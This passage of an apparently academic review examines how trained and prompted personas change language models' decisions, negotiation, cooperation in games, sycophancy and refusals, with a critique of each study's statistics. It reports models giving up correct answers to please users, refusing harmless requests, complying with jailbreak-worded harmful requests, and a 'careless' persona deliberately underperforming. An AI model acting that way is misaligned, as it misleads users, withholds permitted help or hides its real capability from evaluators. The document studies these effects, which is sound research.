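| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 / 10.7 / 68.4 | 20.9 / 37.8 / 3.4 | 36.1 / 20.2 / 84.0 |
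| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.3 / 87.9 / 93.2 | 49.0 / 57.5 / 40.0 | 86.6 / 81.5 / 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 / 63.6 / 67.1 | 34.0 / 37.5 / 30.6 | 64.7 / 64.7 / 68.1 |

In nearly every cell, the Thinking and Feeling members fall on opposite sides of their starting model, so a pipeline effect shared by both can't explain the gap between them. In an exception, a share-trading task, Llama 3.2 3B sold in 38.8% of cases before training, while its Thinking member sold in 26.8% and its Feeling member in 8.5%. Part of both drops may come from the training procedure.

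The Qwen models did shift strongly on a few tasks. Qwen2.5 7B chose a faster, more expensive route in 27.1% of cases, its Thinking member in 68.6% and its Feeling member in 10.5%. By contrast, every version of both Llama models took the earlier of two payments every time, and every version of Llama 3.1 8B always took the faster route. The starting models already made these choices 100% of the time, so only a shift toward the other option could have been measured, and no answer changed.

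The questionnaire predicted the size of these effects poorly. The Feeling and Thinking versions differed by 9 answers out of 46 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 11 for Qwen2.5 3B, but the gap between them in "unclear" readings was 58 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Qwen.

### Accuracy and readiness to commit

Human annotators labelled the indirect replies, so this task also has correct answers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 58.5%, its Thinking member 70.5% and its Feeling member 23.6%. Much of the gap between the two members probably reflects how readily each commits to an answer rather than a difference in capability. The answer "unclear" was rarely correct. The unmodified Qwen2.5 3B chose it for 89.3% of replies and was right about only 12.1% of all replies, so at least 86% of its "unclear" readings were wrong.

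Another interpretation task, CommitmentBank, asks whether a speaker believes a statement mentioned in a passage. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B was 9 points more accurate on it than the Thinking version, so Thinking was not better at interpretation in general. A persona that makes a model more decisive will help on tasks where definite answers tend to be right and may hurt on others.

### Negotiation

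In the bargaining tasks, the model is selling something and can accept a buyer's offer, make a counter-offer or walk away. Liu and colleagues tested 900 offers ranging from 40% to 90% of the asking price. Three of the four models made a counter-offer in almost every case, whatever their persona. In the fourth, Qwen2.5 3B, the Thinking member walked away from 0.9% of offers and the Feeling member from 28%.

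The gap widened when a program continued the bargaining. Within three choices, the Feeling version of Qwen2.5 3B had walked away from 48.2% of negotiations and the Thinking version from 0.3%. The other three models almost never walked away. Feeling overlaps with agreeableness in people, so a researcher might have expected the Feeling version to accept poor offers instead.

Llama 3.1 8B's results depended heavily on the design of the task. It never walked away in the 900-offer test. In a separate test with 315 inputs, also based on offers from 40% to 90% of the asking price, the unmodified model walked away 80 percentage points more often at the lowest offer than at the highest. Its Feeling member walked away 26 percentage points more often than its Thinking member. The 900-offer test alone would have shown no effect of persona on this model's bargaining.

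### Letters and formats

A preference for the letter B could explain the machine result more simply than a preference for the familiar. Machine A always has fewer past results, so a member that prefers the letter B will seem to prefer the better-tested machine. Feeling members also chose B more often than Thinking members in the lottery task, in all four models. In Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling members chose B 91.5% of the time and Thinking members 38.3%.

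Swapping the labels would separate the two preferences. Let p₁ be how often a member chooses the less-tried machine when it is called A, and p₂ how often it does so when the machine is called B. Then

preference for the less-tried machine = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

preference for the letter A = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B has a p₁ of 31.3%. If p₂ were also about 31%, the model would really be avoiding the less-tried machine. If p₂ were 68.7%, the average would be 50%, and the letter would explain the whole deviation of p₁ from 50%.

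A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues used both orders, and its results leave the possibility open. It showed the models risky choices with and without the expected payoffs written out. Adding the payoffs changed 82.5% of the choices made by the Thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50% of those made by the Feeling version, which changed exactly half its choices for each of the 20 sets of payoffs. A model that always names the same letter under one prompt and always picks the same lottery under the other would produce this pattern, though other behaviour could also produce it.

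Format causes a similar problem in CommitmentBank, where the model should reply with only "true", "false" or "uncertain". The Feeling version of Llama 3.1 8B began 96% of its replies with "uncertain", compared with 79% for the starting model and 49% for the Thinking version. But the Feeling version usually added an explanation, which broke the required format.

| Llama 3.1 8B on CommitmentBank | Starting model | Thinking | Feeling |
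|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with only a label, out of 1,009 | 580 | 819 | 77 |
| "Uncertain" on the 75 inputs where all three gave only a label | 36 | 27 | 37 |

All 932 of the Feeling member's replies that included an explanation began with "uncertain", compared with 38 of the 77 that gave just a label. On the 75 inputs where every version followed the format, the Feeling member answered "uncertain" no more often than the starting model, though those inputs may be unusually clear. The Feeling member may have judged most passages ambiguous and explained why. Alternatively, training may have taught it to write in sentences, and "uncertain" leads into an explanation more naturally than "true" does. Liu and colleagues conclude that their audit does not establish an effect independent of format.

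A builder could replace the words with arbitrary codes and rotate what each code means. No code would then lead into an explanation more naturally than another, and the rotation would cancel out any preference for a particular letter. The builder would still need to count unreadable replies. In a supplementary test, an extraverted version of Llama 3.2 3B gave no readable label for 94.3% of the CommitmentBank inputs, so its remaining answers provide almost no evidence about its judgement.

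### Feeling or hedging

In many of the Llama results, the Feeling members put off making a commitment. They call replies unclear and ask for more information. In the share-trading task, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B neither bought nor sold in 91.5% of cases, compared with 36.3% for the Thinking version. The models may have learned this behaviour directly from the training data.

The training pairs come from *Machine Mindset* (Cui, Lv and colleagues, 2023). *Machine Mindset* took instructions from Alpaca, a public training dataset, and used ChatGPT to assign each to the most fitting of the four MBTI dimensions. ChatGPT then wrote two answers, one for each end of that dimension. Suppose its Feeling answers often begin "It depends on what matters to you", while its Thinking answers name the best option. A model trained to prefer the Feeling answers would learn to hedge, even if it learned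 nothing about empathy or values. Counting such phrases in both sets of answers would show whether this is a serious problem.

Results for the other MBTI dimensions also suggest that the effect isn't specific to Feeling. Liu and colleagues trained members for each of these dimensions on three of the four models. Sensing means attending to concrete facts, and Intuition means attending to patterns and possibilities. Judging means preferring to have things settled, and Perceiving means preferring to keep options open. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

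| Pair of members | Called a reply unclear | Asked more about a film |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking / Feeling | 2.7% / 72.4% | 5.9% / 74.8% |
| Extraversion / Introversion | 5.6% / 78.5% | 17.6% / 89.9% |
| Sensing / Intuition | 2.3% / 53.5% | 1.7% / 95.0% |
| Judging / Perceiving | 21.9% / 41.2% | 5.0% / 100.0% |

The direction was the same in both Qwen models. Only the Perceiving description clearly predicts this behaviour. It's not obvious why introverts should find other people's replies harder to interpret.

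The prompted members are evidence that the training data isn't the whole explanation. The Feeling prompt instructs the model to base decisions on empathy and personal values, the Thinking prompt instructs it to be logical and consistent, and neither mentions uncertainty. The next table compares the gap between Feeling and Thinking, in percentage points, after training and with prompts alone.

| Feeling minus Thinking | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
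|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear replies, trained | +69.7 | +57.6 | +5.3 | +3.5 |
| Unclear replies, prompted | +2.6 | +7.5 | +6.6 | +14.4 |
| Less-tried machine, trained | −52.9 | −34.5 | −17.5 | −6.9 |
| Less-tried machine, prompted | −15.2 | −30.0 | −10.4 | −14.2 |
| Asked more, trained | +68.9 | +63.9 | +10.1 | +3.4 |
| Asked more, prompted | −4.2 | +13.4 | +16.8 | +41.2 |

The prompted gap has the same direction as the trained gap in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The table shows this only because it compares the two personas with each other. Both prompts made every model call fewer replies unclear than it did without a prompt, so comparing the Feeling prompt with the starting model would have suggested that Feeling reduces hedging.

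For Qwen2.5 7B, all three gaps are larger with prompts than after training. This shows that a persona can change its decisions, so the small shifts after training probably reflect weak training. The two Llama models usually show the opposite, with gaps of around 60 points after training and much smaller gaps with prompts. Hedging in the training pairs could account for much of the difference between their trained and prompted gaps.

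Prompts for Introversion, Intuition and Perceiving also produced more "unclear" readings than their opposites in all three models tested. One explanation is that language models associate these three MBTI poles, like Feeling, with tentative people. ChatGPT would then have written tentative answers for all four, and the tested models would act tentatively when a prompt names one. If so, SPACE measures a real effect of character, but the trait involved is tentativeness, and a Feeling prompt is only one way to produce it. Training a member of the suite to be tentative, without mentioning values or empathy, would test this.

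### What the significance tests cover

Liu and colleagues used paired permutation tests. If persona had no effect, swapping the Thinking and Feeling members' answers to the same questions should not systematically change the gap between them. The researchers swapped answers at random up to 99,999 times and counted how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. They swapped answers to related questions together because the 4,160 machine choices, for example, come from the records of only 26 people. They applied Holm's correction within each group of tests.

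On the interpretation tasks, 34 of 36 differences in how often members used a label were significant. On the four main decision tasks, the Feeling and Thinking members differed significantly in 11 of 16 comparisons. They differed on the machine task in all four models, on lottery choices and responses to film recommendations in every model except Qwen2.5 7B, and on responses to travel proposals only in Llama 3.2 3B. A further set of tests gave the model feedback during a conversation. None of the 72 comparisons in that set was significant, but each domain had only two scenarios.

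These tests show that the gaps would probably reappear with similar questions, but they can't show whether the gaps would reappear if the members were retrained, because each member was trained only once. If training runs varied as much as in the design section's invented example, that variation could easily produce the 3.5-point gap in "unclear" readings for Qwen2.5 7B, despite its corrected p-value of 0.00035, but not gaps of 58 or 70 points.

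The agreement between models is somewhat reassuring, because if the direction of each gap were random, all four would agree on any one measure about one time in eight. But all four trained on the same pairs, so a flaw in those pairs would also produce agreement. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, since they planned it after collecting the answers. They also gave the trained members opposing prompts, and about three-quarters of the shifts kept their direction.

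### Cooperation in repeated games

Economic games allow a more direct test of how members treat others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) reports ten-round games that GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played against five simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. *Tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the model defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

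The researchers first gave each model a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. All three described themselves as very agreeable, with average scores of 4.24 to 4.27 out of 5. Each model then played 100 games against every program under several prompts. One prompt contained only the rules, and another added the model's own Big Five scores. Each of the others changed one of those scores to 1 or 5 and kept the other four the same.

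Adding a model's own personality scores to the prompt made all three models more cooperative overall. Without the scores, GPT-5 often defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. With them, it cooperated almost all the time with tit for tat, grim trigger and the program that always cooperates. Sakai and colleagues therefore used the prompt with the model's own scores as the baseline for the extreme personas. If they had used a prompt with only the rules, they might have mistaken the effect of mentioning personality at all for the effect of the changed trait.

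Agreeableness mattered most. With an agreeableness score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of the five programs. Raising the score to 5 had a smaller effect than lowering it to 1, but it was also a smaller change, about 0.7 points compared with about 3.3. The extra cooperation with programs that defect was smaller in the newer models. The researchers tested differences only within each model, so this trend is less certain than the effect of agreeableness.

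The payoffs in the next table follow from the rules. They show what three ways of playing earn over ten rounds.

| Opponent | Cooperate every round | Defect every round | Defect only in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 32 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Tit for tat or grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 32 |

A model that always defects scores well against a program that always cooperates, but gets less than half the points it could have earned against tit for tat. A disagreeable persona might accept that loss, or the model might have stopped accounting for how its opponent would respond, which would be closer to a loss of capability.

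The experiment controls part of this because every persona uses the same model and the prompts differ by a single number, so their length and format are almost perfectly matched. But Sakai and colleagues don't report a capability test for each persona. They could have asked each one what it would earn by always defecting against tit for tat. If the disagreeable persona correctly answered 14 and still defected, its choice would be better evidence of character.

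The result is also partly circular, because Sakai and colleagues define agreeableness as including cooperativeness. They argue that the models did more than match words, because the models adjusted to their opponents. The models did so in most conditions, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 with an agreeableness score of 1 treated every opponent the same. Both also defected throughout against a program that always cooperated, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the models were not clearly exploitative. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the framing of a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. In that research, the persona effects that carried over between framings came from descriptions whose words map onto actions, and "agreeable" maps easily onto "cooperate".

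An earlier experiment avoided naming the trait in the prompt during the game. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) steered the internal activity of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, while it played ten-round games. According to Sakai and colleagues, raising agreeableness or conscientiousness made the model more cooperative and easier to exploit, which reduced its payoffs. Because steering and prompting gave similar results, the effect is less likely to depend on the model seeing a low score in the prompt. The circularity remains, though, because the steering patterns came from contrasting prompts about the same traits.

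Fixed programs also can't show how people respond to a persona. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* paired human participants with GPT-4 agents prompted to role-play as cooperative, selfish or fair, with 144 agents of each kind. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with one another (the "machine penalty"), and only the fair agents overcame this. The most cooperative persona may therefore not get the most cooperation from others, so a negotiation test should record the partner's behaviour as well as the model's.

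## Measuring refusal, sycophancy and other safety-related behaviour

Most chat models could write a convincing fake job reference, but many will refuse. Safety tests work well on a matched suite because they measure propensity, meaning what a model is willing to do. If two models in the suite could write the reference equally well but only one does, the difference probably comes from character.

A difference in capability can look like a difference in willingness. Suppose a user asks for a forged doctor's note, and a member of the suite misunderstands and replies with general facts about sick leave, neither helping nor refusing. A program that searches for refusal phrases would count this reply as compliance, while a judge looking for usable help would count it as safe. It is better to record "helped", "refused" and "neither" separately, and to check that "neither" is equally common in every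 member.

Sycophancy tests have a similar problem. When a user objects to a member's answer about the capital of Australia, the member may change it simply because the first answer was a guess. Using only questions that every member answers correctly when nobody objects removes most of this effect.

The test also needs harmless requests, because a member that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. *Personascope*'s value-drift score counts only movement towards harm, so it would not distinguish a member that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything. The next table is an invented example.

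| Member | Helps with harmless requests | Helps with harmful requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Member A | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Member B | 88% | 12% | 76 points |

Member A is more reluctant to help with anything. Member B has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

### Big Five prompts on five benchmarks

Fitz and colleagues gave their lists of adjectives to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models, then ran five benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. ETHICS covers five areas of morality, including everyday moral judgement. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. In the sycophancy test, the user rejected the model's answer to a factual question, and the researchers counted how often the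 model changed its answer.

Low conscientiousness and low agreeableness had the largest effects. The table shows the change in percentage points from the same model with no persona.

| Model | Low conscientiousness: TruthfulQA | Everyday morality | MMLU | Low agreeableness: TruthfulQA | Everyday morality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −38.8 | −32.7 | −16.8 | −2.7 | −30.1 | −0.8 |
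| Llama 3 70B | −28.2 | −21.8 | −8.0 | −14.3 | −28.6 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.0 | −11.7 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −20.0 | −10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −12.2 | −4.8 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −20.2 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.2 | −4.5 | −1.1 | −3.1 | −32.0 | −1.8 |

Low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 20 to 40 points on TruthfulQA and every part of ETHICS. On the same tests, Llama 3 70B lost between 5 and 29 points, and Llama 4 Maverick never lost more than about 12. Of the models tested, the paper's main text discusses these three and incorrectly reports that all of them lost 20 to 40 points on safety tasks.

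GPT-4.1's losses also came with a large drop on MMLU, so they could reflect lost capability. Its WMDP scores fell by 14 to 19 points, about as much as its MMLU score. A model that answers fewer questions about weapons correctly is, if anything, less dangerous, though the paper counts this drop among the harms to safety.

Fitz and colleagues suggest that the careless persona may underperform without lacking competence, and one of their results supports this. When they added the adjectives for low agreeableness and high neuroticism to those for low conscientiousness, GPT-4.1's MMLU score rose from 67.8% to 84.1%, close to its normal 84.6%. The prompt still called the model lazy and careless, so the model must have had the knowledge already. With the low-conscientiousness adjectives alone, it may have chosen wrong answers in character or replied without clearly naming an option.

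The careless GPT-4.1 also changed its answer in 98.8% of the sycophancy conversations, up from 9.5%. Its first answer was right 64% of the time. Even if it changed every wrong answer, it must also have changed about 98% of its right ones, so correcting mistakes can't explain the result.

Low agreeableness gives a cleaner contrast, because everyday moral judgement fell by 20 to 32 points while MMLU fell by less than 2 in three of the five models. The persona prompt largely explains this, though, because it describes the model as "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest". On a questionnaire, GPT-4.1's psychopathy score rose from 1.33 to 4.56 out of 5. All five models scored between 38% and 45% on everyday morality. The original ETHICS questions on this have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The models seem to have recognised the expected answer fairly often and given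 the other one. This shows that they can play an immoral character, but it doesn't show how a merely blunt or competitive one would behave.

High extraversion had a smaller but more informative effect. It lowered TruthfulQA scores in all five models, by 3 to 9 points, although none of the adjectives (friendly, talkative, bold and so on) is about truth. MMLU scores fell by less than 4 points in every model, and by only 0.1 in GPT-4.1.

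### Choosing a control for the prompts

The study has no neutral control prompt. The nearest substitute asks for a medium level of all five traits, but that is already a change for most chat models, and the prompt is longer than those for a single trait. Comparing personas with this substitute still shows which results depend on using no prompt as the baseline.

High extraversion still lowered TruthfulQA scores when compared with the all-medium prompt, by 6 to 17 points, and lowered them by 6 to 13 points relative to low extraversion. The effect of low agreeableness on everyday morality also holds up in the all-medium comparison, at 18 to 32 points. Fitz and colleagues report that high conscientiousness improved reasoning about duties by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama 3 70B, but most of this benefit disappears against the all-medium prompt, where the gains are 1.4 and 2.8 points.

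For sycophancy, the choice of control changes the conclusion. The table shows how often each model changed its answer after the user rejected it.

| Model | No persona | All traits medium | Low agreeableness | High agreeableness | High extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 16.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2% | 69.2% | 6.4% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7% | 77.4% | 58.1% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
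| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.5% | 48.8% | 23.9% | 51.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 36.5% | 13.2% | 40.0% | 26.3% |

High agreeableness made only GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B more sycophantic than they were with no persona, but it made all five models more sycophantic than they were with the all-medium prompt, by 2 to 24 points. The two comparisons disagree because the all-medium prompt itself made every model less likely to change its answer. Comparing high agreeableness with low avoids this problem, and every model was more sycophantic with high agreeableness, by 14 to 86 points. Extraversion had a less consistent effect. In DeepSeek-V3, the extraverted member gave in less often than the introverted one.

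The low-agreeableness member therefore looks less safe on the moral questions and safer on sycophancy.

### Two models and twenty questions

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona affects a strongly aligned model as much as a weakly aligned one. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Amazon's Nova Lite, which they describe as having lighter alignment training. Each model ran without a system prompt, with a prompt for a high level of each Big Five trait, and with a "Skeptic" prompt that told it to question assumptions and point out flaws.

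The models did five tasks: solving maths problems, finding bugs in code, brainstorming, critical analysis and resisting sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a user confidently stated something false and the model either corrected it or agreed. The study had 1,800 runs, including those for two baselines that used ordinary prompting techniques, but only 20 for each combination of model, prompt and task. The table shows how many of the 20 false claims each model accepted.

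| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| High openness | 3 | 9 |
| High conscientiousness | 3 | 8 |
| High extraversion | 3 | 10 |
| High agreeableness | 3 | 7 |
| High neuroticism | 4 | 9 |
| Skeptic | 3 | 1 |

Claude stayed at 15% apart from one result of 20%, while Nova ranged from 5% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues call the minimum alignment that a model keeps under any persona its *alignment floor*. They conclude that Claude has a high floor, so developers can safely customise its personality, and that Nova has none.

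They also conclude that extraversion is a stronger cause of sycophancy than agreeableness. Those two personas differ by three answers out of 20, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.52 for that difference. The published p-values, 0.17 for extraversion and 0.046 for the Skeptic, compare Nova's personas with the run that had no system prompt. Both are one-sided, meaning they count only differences in the observed direction. The usual two-sided values are about 0.33 and 0.09.

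Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that single comparisons are weak evidence and rely on the overall pattern. All five Big Five personas made Nova more sycophantic, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they all use the same control run. If the personas had no effect, the six results would be equally likely to fall in any order, and the control would come out lowest up to one time in six (17%), so the pattern is much weaker evidence than 3.1% suggests.

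The personas also differed in strength. On a ten-item questionnaire, the extraversion prompt raised Nova's extraversion from 2 to 5, while the agreeableness prompt could raise agreeableness only from 4 to 5. For each point the trait rose, sycophancy rose by about 7 percentage points for extraversion and 5 for agreeableness, so most of the apparent gap between the two disappears. The neuroticism prompt failed the persona check. Nova's score fell from 2 to 1, and Claude refused to fill in the questionnaire.

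The control also had no system prompt. All five trait prompts shifted Nova in the same direction, which could be the effect of adding any personality instruction.

The evidence for Claude's steadiness across personas is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of Nova's personas, but the finding may not generalize far. If Claude independently had a 15% chance of accepting each claim, its totals would typically vary by about 1.6 answers between prompts. The nearly identical totals suggest that the same three claims misled it each time and that the other 17 were too easy to reveal a difference. Harder claims might show that persona affects Claude too.

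Zhang and colleagues propose a test that developers could run before release. They take the difference between a model's highest and lowest sycophancy rates across personas, and treat anything under 10 points as safe. With 20 independent questions per persona, this test would fail most models. A model with a true rate of 30% under all seven prompts would show an average range of

2.7 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.28

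or 28 points, from chance alone. (The factor 2.7 is the average range of seven normally distributed values, in standard deviations.) It takes about 150 questions per persona to bring the average down to 10 points. Fewer are needed if every persona gets the same questions.

### Scepticism as a defence

The Skeptic prompt had the largest effect on Nova, cutting accepted falsehoods from six to one. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, placing such a prompt beneath whatever persona a customer chooses, so that an enthusiastic assistant would still check claims before agreeing.

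The result follows almost directly from the instruction not to accept claims at face value. Every claim in the test was also false, so a model that contradicted everything would have scored perfectly. Half the claims should be true. If the sceptical member rejects 95% of the false claims but also 60% of the true ones, it has mostly become contrary, whereas if it rejects only 5% of the true ones, the persona has made it more discerning.

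### Do effects carry over between models?

Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of personas on Nova and Claude across the 35 combinations of prompt and task. The rank correlation was 0.006, which would mean that developers could not predict a persona's effect on Claude from its effect on Nova. They conclude that developers must test personas separately on every model.

That is sensible advice, but such a low correlation doesn't prove that the effects are unrelated. Both models got every maths problem right, so personas had no room to change those scores, and Claude's sycophancy hardly moved. Random error also pulls a correlation towards zero:

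observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in model 1 × reliability in model 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between personas. If it were 0.2 in both models, the correlation would be only about 0.2 even if the personas had identical effects in both. With 35 points, the 95% confidence interval around the observed correlation of 0.006 runs from about -0.33 to 0.34. It includes both 0.2 and zero, so we can't tell identical effects measured this unreliably from no relationship.

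Fitz and colleagues found more agreement between models, at least for large effects. Low agreeableness reduced moral accuracy and answer-changing in all five of their models, though the drop in answer-changing ranged from 8 to 73 points. The direction of a strong effect may carry over between models more reliably than its size.

### Frustration, harmful requests and needless refusals

*Persona Cartography* tested suite members whose personas were trained rather than prompted. Its frustration experiment followed work by Soligo and other researchers, which found that Gemma 3 27B's replies become increasingly desperate when it can't solve a problem. One reply included "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP". The researchers gave Gemma impossible problems in eight-turn conversations, and a judge model scored its replies for frustration.

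The high-neuroticism adapter increased frustration and the low-neuroticism adapter reduced it. The control adapter also had some effect, so comparing either adapter only with the unmodified Gemma would misstate the size of that adapter's effect, but the difference between the high and low adapters remains. The finding is close to a persona check, since frustration is part of neuroticism. It is useful in practice because a removable adapter can reduce an unwanted habit in a finished model.

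Two further experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. On CoCoNot, a benchmark that includes requests a model should turn down, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. WildJailbreak contains harmless requests as well as harmful ones worded to get around a model's safeguards. On this benchmark, raising agreeableness made the model comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. No single adapter reduced compliance with harmful requests while keeping needless refusals low.

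Raising conscientiousness had only a small effect on harmful compliance and almost none on needless refusals. But combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness adapters and adjusting their scales reduced harmful compliance with very little increase in needless refusals. This combination looks more like member B in the invented table than member A.

It is not clear why the combination works. If the two effects added up, the combined member at full strength would refuse about as many harmless requests as the agreeable one. Either the adapters interact, or the improvement comes from using agreeableness at a lower scale. Testing the agreeableness adapter alone at that lower scale would separate these explanations. The researchers also chose this pair after seeing how the individual adapters performed on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may be luck. They repeated the comparison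 on a larger set of prompts, which helps, but a different benchmark would be a stronger test.

### Is an agreeable model safer?

The findings on agreeableness seem to conflict. More agreeable members refuse harmful requests more often, but they also give in more readily to users who are wrong. The three studies used different descriptions of the trait, which may explain some of the conflict.

| Study | What its description of agreeableness includes | Main result |
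|---|---|---|
| *Persona Cartography* | Trust and compliance, but also altruism and concern for others | Lower agreeableness increased harmful compliance |
| Fitz and colleagues | Trust and cooperation, but also honesty, morality and altruism | Lower agreeableness worsened moral judgement and reduced sycophancy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trust, cooperation and a preference for consensus, with no mention of honesty or altruism | Higher agreeableness led Nova to accept one more false claim out of 20 |

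When a user makes a harmful request, two parts of agreeableness conflict. Compliance inclines the model to help the user, while altruism inclines it to protect whoever would get hurt. When a user wrongly corrects a fact, there is usually no victim, so only the inclination to go along with the user remains. The same character could therefore refuse to help with a fraud and still apologise for a mistake it hadn't made. On this reading, the studies are compatible and look contradictory only because "agreeableness" covers both compliance and altruism.

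The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. *Persona Cartography*'s control adapter raised wrongful apologies almost as much as high agreeableness did, so that test is weak evidence about the trait. Concern for victims also doesn't obviously explain why the agreeable member refused harmless requests, which suggests a more general reluctance. And lowering agreeableness may weaken refusals by moving the model away from its usual assistant character, regardless of what the description includes about other people.

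A builder could test this explanation by splitting agreeableness into narrower facets. *Persona Cartography*'s constitutions already describe such facets for each trait, such as self-efficacy within conscientiousness, so the statements about agreeableness should be easy to divide. The builder would train one member only on trust and compliance and another only on altruism and sympathy, and compare both with the same control. If the explanation is right, the compliant member should give in to false corrections and help with harmful requests more often, while the altruistic member should refuse harmful requests without giving in to false corrections. If both behave like the original agreeable member, the definitions do not explain the disagreement.

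## Testing whether a persona effect holds under other prompts, models and longer conversations

Suppose the agreeable member of a suite accepts more poor offers than the disagreeable one. If the researchers reword the offer, rebuild the suite from another model or make the offer at the end of a long conversation, the difference may shrink, disappear or reverse. Most of the experiments described so far used one wording and a short exchange, so they don't show whether the difference would hold.

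### Measuring whether an effect carries over

*The Alignment Floor* found almost no correlation between persona effects on Claude and on Nova, but 20 questions per persona were too few to be conclusive. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a pretrained model and the same model after general post-training. The personas came from prompts, not from persona training. Each prompt stated one fact about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", described a situation and asked the model to choose answer A or B. The facts covered 57 attributes, including age, country, values, health and daily habits.

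The researchers measured persona effects in log odds. For one prompt, the log odds of answer A are

z = log p(A) − log p(B)

This is 0 when the model gives both answers the same probability and positive when it favours A. The effect of an attribute is the change in z when one value of the attribute replaces another and the rest of the prompt stays the same:

d = z(first value) − z(second value)

A *gain* is an effect after post-training divided by the same effect before it. In an invented example, changing the persona from cautious to bold raises a pretrained model's probability of giving answer A from 50% to 62%, an effect of 0.5 in log odds. After post-training, the same change raises the probability from 50% to 73%, an effect of 1.0, so the gain for risk tolerance is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2. Changing the persona's gender has an effect of 0.4 before post-training and 0.2 after it, so the gain for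 gender is 0.5.

The simplest prediction, *shared scaling*, uses one gain for every attribute. With x for the effect before training and y for the effect after it, the best shared gain is

g = Σxy / Σx² = (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5² + 0.4²) = 1.41

The next table applies the shared gain and the separate gains to a new question.

| Attribute | Effect before training | Prediction, shared gain | Prediction, separate gains | Actual effect after training |
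|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If ŷ is the predicted effect, the score for a set of predictions is

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

Q² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting that personas have no effect. Here it is 0.91 for the shared gain and 0.99 for the separate gains. When separate gains predict better on new questions, training has changed which attributes matter, not only how strongly the model responds to personas in general.

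Zhou and colleagues fitted gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They allowed each attribute a separate gain for each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements), for a total of 171 gains per pair. The separate gains helped most in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where they improved the result by 3.1 points. In the other six pairs, the difference ranged from −0.02 to 2.1 points. Only the improvements in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 were significant after correction.

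A shared gain can't fully describe how training changed OLMo-3, because it strengthened 157 of the 171 effects but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of question. But using separate gains reduced the typical prediction error only from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds. An error of 1 is the difference between a 50% and a 73% chance of choosing A, so although the pattern is real, it can't accurately predict how a persona will answer any one question.

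The type of training also affected how persona effects changed. In three model families, the researchers could compare supervised fine-tuning with the DPO stage that followed. For fine-tuning, multiplying every persona effect by the same factor still left 63% to 97% of the error that came from assuming the effects had not changed. For DPO, it left only 22% to 31%. DPO therefore mostly strengthened or weakened the effects together, while fine-tuning changed their relative sizes. A builder has more reason to measure a prompted suite again when a developer updates the starting model by fine-tuning than by DPO.

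### Borrowing results from another model

Gains measured on one model transferred poorly to another when Zhou and colleagues tested all 42 ways of taking gains from one pair and using them on another. They kept the pattern of gains across attributes but rescaled it with one multiplier fitted to the new pair. The transferred gains did worse than shared scaling, which uses nothing from another pair, in 40 of the 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29.

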